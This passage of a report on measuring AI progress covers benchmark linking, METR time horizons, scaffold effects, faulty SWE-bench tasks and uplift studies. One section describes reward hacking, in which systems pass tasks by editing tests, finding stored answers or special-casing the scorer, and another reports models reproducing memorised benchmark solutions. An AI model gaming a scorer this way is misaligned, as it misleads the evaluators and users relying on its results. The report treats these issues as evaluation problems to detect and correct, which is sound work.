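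The real data set has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models link few benchmarks to one another. A least-squares procedure then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the observed scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The researchers fixed the zero and unit of the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

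On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 at high effort 2.65. The leading models gained about 0.55 a year. Epoch AI keeps a version of the scale up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index. When Epoch changed the units, GPT-5's score went from about 2.7 to 150, as Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability*, an essay on whether AI progress has a meaningful scale.

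The researchers varied several of their choices to see whether the results depended on them:

| Change to the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixing the scale on another benchmark | Very small changes in most capabilities |
| Dropping benchmarks at random, 100 times | A median gain of 0.54 a year, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64 |
| Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% | An equally good fit |
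| Adding the sparse data from before 2023 | A gain of 0.42 a year |
| Comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't | Capabilities 0.12 higher on the first group, within chance |

The yearly gain is therefore fairly stable for models since 2023, but less stable over longer periods. Difficulty estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are also less reliable. If almost every model scores near zero on a benchmark, the scores contain little information about how hard it is, and the researchers think their method tends to overestimate its difficulty.

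They also compared their scale with METR's. Using about 60% of the models that both had measured, they fitted

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5 the formula gives about 3 hours, compared with METR's own figure of 2 hours 17 minutes. This is a prediction in the sense of the table above. It can place an untested model roughly on METR's scale, but it can't replace a METR measurement.

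The formula's main weakness for an evaluator whose set-up is changing is that it has no term for the set-up. Epoch ran five of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions. The other scores came from outside sources that generally did not use the same scaffold for every model, and where a model had several results from different settings, the researchers kept the highest. A better scaffold can therefore make a model appear more capable.

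An evaluator can adapt the method by treating the same benchmark in two set-ups as two benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. If only the difficulty differs, the new set-up shifts every model's measured capability by the same amount. If the slope differs, the new set-up stretches or compresses the gaps between models.

### Linking Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

METR's move to a new task suite and platform appears to have stretched the scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, linked the two versions through seven systems that have a horizon on both, by fitting the line

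log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

The estimate of b is 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old scale corresponds to 1.206 doublings on the new. If b were 1, every horizon would have changed by the same factor. Two systems whose old horizons differ fourfold, or by two doublings, are 2.412 doublings apart on the new scale, a factor of about 5.3. At the ends of the interval, the factor would be 4.1 or 6.9.

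Applying the same slope to METR's old doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023 gives 165 / 1.206, or 137 days, close to the new figure of 131. The two calculations share data, so one does not confirm the other, but a reader comparing the old and new charts could easily mistake most of the drop from 165 to 131 days for faster progress. The link cannot show which version has the better scale.

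Seven systems are too few to settle how large the stretch is. Leaving out one system at a time moves the slope between 1.126 and 1.275. With seven systems, the chance of detecting a stretch reaches 80% only when the slope differs from 1 by about 0.25, so a smaller stretch would often be missed. Even a slope of 1.1 turns ten doublings into eleven, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 31 systems with a similar spread of horizons.

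The spread of the anchors matters as much as their number. If the logarithms of the horizons covered twice the range, about ten systems would work as well as 31. This is another reason to include some very weak and very strong models in a bridge study. METR has already measured 14 models on both versions, so a fuller link would need no new runs.

The method also treats the old horizons as exact. Random errors in them tend to make the fitted line too flat, so the real stretch may be larger. However, errors that both versions share could make the line too steep. A model that allows for errors in both sets of horizons would be better.

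Costa tried the same approach on two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six systems. Here the slope depended on how the scores were written down:

| Scale for the scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds, the logarithm of correct answers divided by wrong ones | 0.98 |
| Probit, a similar scale based on the normal distribution | 1.04 |
| Plain percentages | 1.31 |
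| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 |

On the first two scales, MMLU-Pro looks like a uniformly harder version of MMLU, but on the last it seems to double the gaps between systems. Log-odds are a sensible choice for scores that cannot go below 0% or above 100%, because they treat a rise from 98% to 99% as larger than a rise from 50% to 51%. They aren't the only correct choice, so an evaluator should pick the scale before looking at the slope. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning, so even a perfectly straight line would be a concordance.

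### Separate abilities for the model and the scaffold

All the links so far treat a complete system as one test-taker. Few systems appear on more than one agentic leaderboard, but many models do, and so do some scaffolds. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, make use of this by giving each of them its own ability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty)))

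A model of ability 1.5 in a scaffold of ability 0.3 has a 69% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 1. In a scaffold of ability −0.5, the same model has a 50% chance.

They combined SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a benchmark in which agents make programs run faster. To test the formula, they hid the results of systems whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, but never together. They then measured how often the formula gave a success a higher probability than a failure, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The formula did so 93% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 92% on Terminal-Bench. Predicting from each task's average success rate alone gave 85% and 84%. A standard item response model fitted with the hidden results included reached 95% and 94%, so the formula had little room to improve.

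Predicting results on an entirely hidden benchmark was much harder. The researchers had to estimate each task's difficulty from its description, tests and known solution. The best version reached 70% on SWE-bench Pro and 74% on GSO, while a model with access to the results reached 91% on both. Reading the tasks can give a first estimate of how hard a new benchmark is, but it can't replace running some shared models on it.

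Each result reflects only the sum of the model's ability and the scaffold's. If a scaffold has run only one model, and that model has run in no other scaffold, no result can show how much each contributed. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) examined how often this happens. Bulut added a third term for each pair of model and scaffold, then estimated how much each term contributes to the variance in ability between runs.

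| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, where models and scaffolds cross | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models and scaffolds cross | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

"Cross" means that every model has run in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has run at least two models. Across all of SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds have run only one model. For those runs, how the credit is divided between model and scaffold depends largely on the statistical assumptions. Bulut therefore trusts the 81% more than the 53%.

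Another cause of the contrast is that the models vary more in the runs where models and scaffolds cross. The estimated variance between models is three times as large there as in the full data (5.11 against 1.66), while the variance between scaffolds is only a little smaller (0.85 against 1.19). If the models in the crossed runs had varied only as much as in the full data, they would have accounted for 59% of the variance, scaffolds for 30% and model-scaffold pairs for 11%. The shares estimated from the crossed runs are also uncertain because those runs include just ten models and ten scaffolds. The 95% interval is 54% to 93% for the models' share and 2% to 39% for the scaffolds' share.

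These shares therefore describe particular collections of runs. They are consistent with Hardy and colleagues' finding that models and scaffolds had similar spreads on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. One scaffold there was often badly suited to the tasks, whereas public coding leaderboards mostly contain scaffolds that somebody thought good enough to submit, along with models from several generations.

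Bulut also tested whether model and scaffold abilities simply add up, and found that statistically they do not on either benchmark. For example, EPAM's agent gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result (53%) but GPT-4o one of its worst (26%, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds). The typical effect of a particular model-scaffold pairing was 0.54 on SWE-bench Verified, enough to move a 50% chance of success to 63%, and 0.31 on Terminal-Bench, enough to move it to 58%. Ge and colleagues warn that adding abilities may work less well as developers train more models together with specialised scaffolds.

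Even so, the method can estimate how a model and a scaffold would score together when nobody has run that pair. When both had appeared separately in the data, the error averaged 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Using the model's average score in other scaffolds worked about as well on the first benchmark (7.2 points) and slightly worse on the second (4.9). These errors are larger than the gaps between many leading systems, so the estimates can help a buyer draw up a shortlist but not choose the best system.

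Bulut estimated the abilities of 25 models without using any of their runs in the Terminus 2 scaffold, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' performance in Terminus 2. A leaderboard can therefore put models that ran in different scaffolds on roughly one scale, provided enough models ran in more than one scaffold. Its organisers can ensure this overlap by running every new model in one reference scaffold and a few established models in every new scaffold.

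These link runs can be short if the difficulty of each task is known, because a program can then choose each task based on the system's results so far. On SWE-bench Verified, results on 25 tasks chosen this way predicted the score on all 500 to within 3.2 points on average. This works only if the difficulties still apply in the new set-up, so an evaluator should run all the tasks there with at least a few models before relying on a short version.

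Errors in the data can do more harm than the choice of formula. Two of the SWE-bench runs had damaged result files. One file marked every task as failed, although the run's reported score was 69.6%. Including both runs would have raised the variance due to pairs more than fivefold.

### When the anchors drift

Giving each task a single difficulty means assuming that whatever is hard for one system is hard for all of them. Existing data show exceptions. In Ho and colleagues' results, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A link that relied on SWE-bench Verified alone would make Claude models look too capable on the new scale.

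A new architecture could cause larger differences. DiffusionGemma can generate text in blocks or token by token with the same weights, so comparing its scores in the two modes shows how the generation method can change the relative difficulty of benchmarks. Generating in blocks lowered its log-odds of success by 0.87 on the AIME mathematics competition, 0.37 on GPQA-Diamond, 0.20 on a customer service test and 0.11 on LiveCodeBench. An evaluator who used only AIME as an anchor would therefore infer a much larger loss of ability than an evaluator who used only LiveCodeBench. AIME has just 30 problems, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

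When two groups have the same overall ability but one finds a particular question harder, testing specialists call it differential item functioning. To look for it, the evaluator estimates the difficulty of every anchor twice, once from established models and once from the new kind, and subtracts one estimate from the other. Suppose the differences for five anchors are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 1.8 and 0.3. The anchor with the difference of 1.8 has probably drifted, because the other four all shifted by 0.3. Averaging all five would give a shift of 0.6 and make every new system look 0.3 weaker than it is. The evaluator should repeat the link without the suspect anchor and publish both results.

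Checking whether a question has drifted is easier in schools, where thousands of students answer each one. A new AI architecture may have only one or two models to test. If a model's true success rate on a task is 50%, the rate measured over five attempts has a standard error of 22 percentage points, which is too large to show whether that task has drifted. Averaging over 40 similar tasks reduces this error to 3.5 points. An evaluator can therefore check whole groups of tasks, such as mathematics, web tasks or long edits, but should define the groups in advance. Otherwise it is easy to find a group that looks unusual by chance.

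Systems also differ in ways that no grouping will capture. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a system in METR's data attempted the same task repeatedly, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. The usual time-horizon curve would predict about 60%. Some of this gap arises because tasks that take people equally long are not equally hard for AI, but some of it probably reflects the strengths and weaknesses of particular systems. It is therefore safer to link results through many varied tasks than through a few, even if those few are carefully chosen.

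If all the anchors drift by the same amount, comparing them with one another reveals nothing, because the result looks exactly like a change in ability. The evaluator then needs evidence from outside the link:

| Observation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A stored older model scores lower than before on unchanged tasks | The set-up has become harder |
| New models beat the prediction on old public tasks but not on similar, newly written ones | Answers have leaked into training data |
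| Models with a new architecture depart from the prediction on one kind of task, whoever made them | The architecture changes which tasks are hard |
| One developer's models depart from it on the same kind of task, whatever their architecture | The developer's training favours or neglects that skill |

If the tasks that are hard for the new systems still differ from those that are hard for the old ones, a single scale would hide a real difference. The evaluator should then publish a separate scale for each kind of task.

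### Whether the units are equal

Even if results from different set-ups are linked perfectly, a step on the scale may not represent the same amount of capability everywhere. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so there is no firm basis for claiming that one advance was twice as large as another. A degree Celsius is an equal unit because it is the same amount of warming at any starting temperature.

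In the Epoch Capabilities Index, the S-shaped curve determines how many units a gain in score is worth. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a gain from 27% to 50% is worth 1 unit and a gain from 50% to 88% is worth 2. A different curve would give different values, and Ho and colleagues found that a cut-off straight line fits just as well. The method also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the data only support a ranking of the models.

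The time horizon has natural units, but Lewis doubts that they measure capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step between these two releases would be larger than all the progress in AI before Opus 4.5. Minutes may exaggerate the step because the time people need grows roughly exponentially as tasks get harder for them. Part of the exponential growth in horizons would then come from human working times. Taking the logarithm makes the steps more plausible, but does not prove that equal steps on the log scale are equal gains in capability.

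Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a straight line in the logarithm of task length is inaccurate there. Their curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures they tried, mostly because of models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nobody knows the curve's shape for tasks longer than about 30 hours. It could become flat or steep there, and a straight-line fit would not reveal either change.

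The same analysis is also the best reply to Lewis. In a model with one slope for all systems, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor, so the units are equal in that sense. Nguyen and Fithian estimated these abilities without assuming a straight-line relationship between human time and difficulty. After rescaling, their estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's logarithmic chart can therefore serve as a chart of ability on METR's tasks, even where the minutes are misleading.

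The reply is only partial. Both sets of estimates come from the same successes and failures and use the same S-shaped curve, which accounts for some of their agreement. Lewis also anticipates the argument, pointing out that equal steps in the odds of solving test questions need not be equal steps in the skill the questions are meant to measure. Similarly, we would not say that a student who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is 50% better at mathematics than one who scores 4.

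Linking only has to match results on one scale to results on the other, so it doesn't need equal units in this deeper sense. Lewis accepts that the order of models mostly stays the same and that the broad trend of the index would look much the same with another curve.

Claims about acceleration are less reliable. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories with steady progress. Lewis suggests that the apparent acceleration may instead arise because benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones and focus on reasoning, at which the newer models are especially good. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. The index gives each benchmark its own slope to correct for such differences, but the correction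 depends on all the benchmarks' curves having the same shape. METR's suite has a similar divide between very short and longer tasks.

An evaluator can test a claim that progress has accelerated by repeating the analysis with a different curve and by fitting the benchmarks from before and after the suspected change separately. If the acceleration disappears, the evaluator should not report it. Most readers will also find a predicted result on named tasks easier to judge than a number of units on the common scale. For example, an evaluator could report that a system would solve 73% of the 2026 tasks in the 2026 set-up, up from 50% for last year's system, and someone could check this by running the tasks.

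## Recognising when a benchmark no longer fits stronger systems

Linking can place a system on an old scale only while the old tasks still separate it from other systems. Once the best system passes nearly every task that any system could pass, a better one gets almost the same score. A benchmark's ceiling is the level above which its scores no longer distinguish between systems, and it may be well below 100%.

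A benchmark score may stop rising because the benchmark has run out of hard tasks or because faulty tests make the remaining tasks impossible to pass, and the score alone doesn't show which. A rising score can also mislead if systems have found ways to pass the tests without doing the tasks.

| Problem | Sign in the results | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few hard tasks | Very wide intervals for the best systems, especially upwards | Count the tasks that the best systems sometimes pass and sometimes fail |
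| Faulty tasks | Scores level off below 100%, and strong systems from different developers fail the same tasks | Have engineers review those tasks |
| Exploited scorer | Passes on tasks that should be out of reach | Read successful attempts, close the loophole and run the task again |
| Human baseline that no longer applies | Few people finish the tasks, or most human times are estimates | Repeat the analysis with measured times only |
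| Tasks that a team can split | Weak systems pass some tasks far longer than their time horizon | Give a weak system the parts one at a time |

### Too few hard tasks

An attempt tells an evaluator most when its outcome is uncertain. In the simplest item response model, one attempt at a task adds p(1 − p) to the information about a system's ability, where p is its chance of success. A task with a 50% chance adds 0.25, and one with a 98% chance adds 0.02, so it takes about 13 of the easier tasks to replace one of the harder. The standard error of the ability estimate is

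SE = 1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks)

In May 2026, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite had an estimated human time of 16 hours or more. Suppose these five tasks were the only evidence about a system with a 16-hour horizon, and the system had a 50% chance of success on each. With β set to 1 in the time-horizon formula, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the horizon would be 0.89, and the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 92 hours. With fifty such tasks, it would run from about 9 to 28 hours. Shorter tasks also provide some evidence, but less as systems improve. Repeated attempts help less than new tasks, because a system usually passes a given task every time or fails it every time.

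METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called this suite, Time Horizon 1.1, nearly saturated. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR estimated that month that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the suite had plenty of tasks shorter than 12 hours, which provided evidence against a much lower horizon, but few long tasks that could provide evidence against a much higher one.

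On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours, and stopped highlighting exact figures above that length. This was the right way to report a ceiling, because "at least 16 hours" is a useful result and the tasks could not support comparisons based on a figure such as 30 hours.

### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

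The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026. To find out whether the models' limits or faulty tasks explained the slow progress, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

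The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. One task asks for a change to pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code, to show variable types. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A solution that produces correct diagrams but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The original change for one mathematics task fixed three separate problems, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

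If no system could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, just above the best reported result. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks of this kind that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. A model that has memorised answers can therefore score above this apparent limit, and the last few points of its score then reflect exposure to the benchmark.

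OpenAI looked for more evidence of leaked answers by having GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the label django-11099, produced the fix for the username bug, including the exact line numbers. These results show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points they gained from it.

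OpenAI selected tasks for the audit that o3 often failed, so the sample would rarely have included tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions. The 59.4% is therefore not a reliable estimate for the other 362 tasks.

### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents based on Codex then ran tests and inspected the code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgements 249 were broken.

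The top score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound. The best system must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial repair could pass. The agent review listed this as the main fault in about 30 tasks, which leaves at least 26 passes on tasks with some other main fault. On those, the system may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

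Systems can therefore still pass some broken tasks, so subtracting the percentage of broken tasks from 100% does not give a reliable upper limit on scores. But a score higher than the percentage of sound tasks is a clear sign that some passes are weak evidence of ability.

When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro, it noted that stronger models have made such audits much easier, since agents can now inspect hundreds of tasks in a depth that was once too expensive. The makers of a new benchmark could run the same kind of audit before release. They would still need engineers, because engineers found more faults than the agents did and agreed with the agents' choice of category in only 74% of cases.

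### Passing by exploiting the scorer

A system can also pass without a valid solution by editing the tests, finding a stored answer or writing a program that handles only the cases the scorer checks. This is often called reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review each flagged attempt and decide whether to change its score.

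A few exploits matter most near a benchmark's ceiling, because there are so few tasks there. Suppose a system passes 10 of 20 tasks that take people 16 hours, and reviewers find that 4 of the 10 passes were illegitimate:

| Treatment of the four attempts | Success rate | Time horizon, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 50% | 16 hours |
| Leave them out | 37.5% | 9.6 hours |
| Count them as failures | 30% | 6.9 hours |

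None of these rules is fully satisfactory. Counting a shortcut as a failure can understate what a system can do, because the system might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. The best remedy is to close the loophole and repeat the attempts. Until then, the evaluator should publish the result with exploits counted as failures, and report how many there were and what the horizon would be if they counted as successes.

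Checking an agent's work gets harder as tasks get longer. A reviewer can read a ten-minute attempt in full, but an attempt at a week-long task may fill thousands of pages. Evaluators can reduce the work by checking every success on the longest tasks and only a random sample of the rest, since the few long tasks affect the estimate most.

### When human times stop being a good yardstick

An hour on METR's scale is an hour of work by a skilled newcomer. The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they don't know the project, so METR thinks they take longer than a regular team member would.

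Typically about four people attempt each task. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Most of the tasks of eight hours or more relied on these estimates, so the scale was least certain in the range the strongest systems had reached.

ErnestScribbler calculated that if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by an amount typical of the differences between people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would hardly affect the doubling time, because old and new systems would shift together. The problem would be more serious if METR's strongest engineers had attempted the hardest tasks. If they needed, for example, 16 hours for a task that would take the usual contractors 32, the top of the scale would be compressed and growth in horizons would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler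 could not test for this without more data and asked METR to provide it.

Better measurements are possible but expensive. Four human attempts at a 40-hour task, at $150 an hour, cost $24,000, so fifty such tasks would cost $1.2 million even if every attempt succeeded. For a task that takes people six months, the leading systems might advance two generations before the first person finished.

### Long tasks that are really many short ones

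METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex program, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately.

Teams of agents make this distinction more important. Suppose a 40-hour task consists of 20 independent two-hour parts, and a system with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing each one. With one attempt per part, its chance of finishing the whole task is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If it can check its work and try each part up to five times, its chance on each part rises to 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and its chance of finishing the whole task rises to about 53%. A scorer would then record a pass on a 40-hour task about half the time, even though the system's horizon is two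 hours. Real attempts at the same part are less independent than this calculation assumes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

MirrorCode, a benchmark METR worked on with Epoch AI, tests whether agents can rebuild existing programs. Its results show that a task's length can be a poor guide to its difficulty. METR reported in April 2026 that agents could already complete some coding tasks that would take people weeks, though the best time horizon on METR's main suite two months earlier had been about 12 hours. One likely reason is that an agent rebuilding a program can compare its output with the original after every step and so deal with mistakes one at a time.

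Tasks that can be split into parts still belong in a benchmark if people need that kind of work done. The evaluator should label them and report their results separately, because success on them is weak evidence of success on a task that one agent must keep in memory from start to finish.

### METR's update of November 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of public models that abilities related to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. METR published a new suite on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer than those used before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

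The strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take people about a work week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year. The previous suite gave doubling times of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, so the new figure alone is not evidence that growth is speeding up or slowing down. The new tasks may account for part of any difference, as they did in January.

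Two of the new tests involve judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, Newsroom America reports that METR now rates Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

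Tests of judgement also have a ceiling set by how well the judges agree. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.64, a model that perfectly predicted everything on which experts agree would still correlate at only √0.64, or 0.8, with either of them. An evaluator needs to know how well the experts agree before deciding that a model at 0.75 has far to go. Averaging scores from more experts raises the ceiling.

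A suite may have enough hard tasks and still give the wrong impression of everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published for their internal research tasks. At 80% reliability, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September 2026, compared with about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work.

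The size of the gap is uncertain, because Naam inferred the METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than using measured ones. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. But other evidence supports the direction of the gap. OpenAI found that its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite, and METR found that agents scored much lower when people judged the whole result than when a program ran tests. METR's horizons are still good evidence about self-contained work with a checkable result, but a one-week horizon does not show that a system can replace an employee for a week.

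### Three ways to continue

**Adding harder tasks** keeps the same measure and makes linking easiest. The difficulty is to stay ahead. If the best horizon is h, the longest tasks that the suite can measure well have length L, and horizons double every d months, the suite will last

d × log₂(L / h) months

With d at 3.6, a suite needs tasks ten times as long as the current best horizon to last a year. Forecasts of the required length have been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called these forecasts much too conservative.

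**Stating tasks by outcome** removes limits that the task's author set unintentionally. The test for the pyreverse task could run the program on a short piece of code and check that the diagram shows the right type. Any repair that worked would pass, whatever its functions were called and whether one agent or fifty wrote it. The scorer then has to define the outcome completely. If a task asks only for a faster training script, an agent could meet the requirement by skipping most of the training, so the scorer also has to test the trained model.

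Many outcomes can be given a graded score, such as a program's running time. A graded score has a higher ceiling than pass or fail, because a better system can keep improving its result. There is still a limit, since a program can run only so fast on a given machine.

**Changing the quantity measured** makes sense when people can no longer use the old one to answer their question. METR's best-known alternative is uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up or improves people's work. The AI doesn't have to finish a task alone, so uplift can cover work in which people supply the judgement and the AI does the rest. But uplift results form a new series, and no statistical link can convert a time horizon into a speed-up.

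### Measuring uplift on one fixed task

The obvious way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to have people do some tasks with it and others without. METR did this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed them down by 20%. When it started a larger study in August 2025, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, which would make the measured speed-up too small. Lower pay also affected who joined, and the researchers could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

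METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published in November 2026, randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to give up AI. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster.

People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because participants were randomly assigned to a model, their skill should not favour either model on average. Using one task avoids comparing the difficulty of different tasks.

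The result covers a single task with an easily measured outcome, so it may not apply to choosing a research question or interpreting a surprising result. The speed-up also depends on the target. If people with Opus 4.6 reached an easier target in two hours and people with Fable 5 reached it in an hour and a half, the speed-up would be only 1.3. Only active human time counts, so an agent that worked unattended overnight could make its user look fast while using a great deal of computation. The comparison also doesn't measure how much either model helps someone who would otherwise work alone.

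Repeating the experiment may give a very different figure. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* re-analyses the study from early 2025, assuming that the effect it measured varies between trials as much as effects in medicine and economics do. Under that assumption, a repeat could plausibly show anything from 55% less time to 193% more. The new pilot has a different design, but an evaluator should still want results from several tasks and groups of participants before treating 1.8 as typical.

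*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a larger version, with 50 tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour. Testing each new model would cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in fields such as AI research. To calculate an absolute speed-up, the proposal compares the measured times with estimates of how long a person would need without AI, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. These estimates become harder to check as fewer people work without AI, but comparing each new model with the previous one requires only measured times.

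Fixed tasks can also stop resembling what people do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value, and warns that the three can differ greatly. Suppose a researcher used to spend nine hours on experiments and one hour on charts. AI makes the experiments 1.1 times as fast and the charts ten times as fast. The original work now takes 8.3 hours, an uplift of 1.2. Because charts are now so quick to make, the researcher spends five hours on each activity. Without AI, that new work would take 55.5 hours, an uplift of 5.6. The gain in value probably lies in between, since the researcher did not think most of the extra charts were worth making before. Fixed tasks are suitable for comparing models, but evaluators who want to know how much AI currently helps people have to update the tasks as people's work changes.

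### Choosing between repair, a new version and retirement

Whether a benchmark still fits stronger systems depends on how many sound tasks separate the best ones. A difference of 1 on the ability scale is enough to raise a 50% success rate to 73%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a benchmark needs roughly 80 tasks on which the systems' chances of success lie between 10% and 90%. With β at 1, detecting a doubling of the time horizon takes about 160 such tasks. These figures assume that the tasks are independent and that each system attempts each task once. Detecting smaller differences takes more tasks.

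| What the evaluator finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| A minority of tasks are faulty or exploitable, and enough sound tasks remain | Repair the benchmark and rescore every system from saved results |
| The tasks are sound and the skill still matters, but too few tasks are hard enough | Publish a new version, keep some old tasks and run several systems on both |
| Answers have leaked widely, the scorer cannot be made reliable, or the skill no longer matters | Retire the benchmark |

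Maintainers should check a benchmark for faults before adding harder tasks, because new tasks made in the same way will probably have the same faults. A single weak task is no reason to retire a benchmark series. SPEC, for example, dropped matrix300 and continued its series with a new suite.

By this rule, METR was right to make a new version, because most of its tasks were usable but too short. OpenAI was also right to stop using SWE-bench Verified. Removing the 82 faulty tasks would leave 418, and if the system with the best score, 80.9%, had passed none of the faulty ones, it had already solved 97% of the rest. Even if it had solved fewer, removing the faulty tasks would not fix the problem of leaked answers.

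The case for giving up SWE-bench Pro is less clear. Removing the 249 tasks the engineers found to be broken leaves 482, of which the best system passed between 70% and 100%. At 70%, about 145 tasks would remain unsolved, which might be enough for a repaired version, but at 100% the benchmark could not measure any further improvement. An evaluator who has the results for individual tasks should use them to calculate the corrected score before giving up the benchmark.

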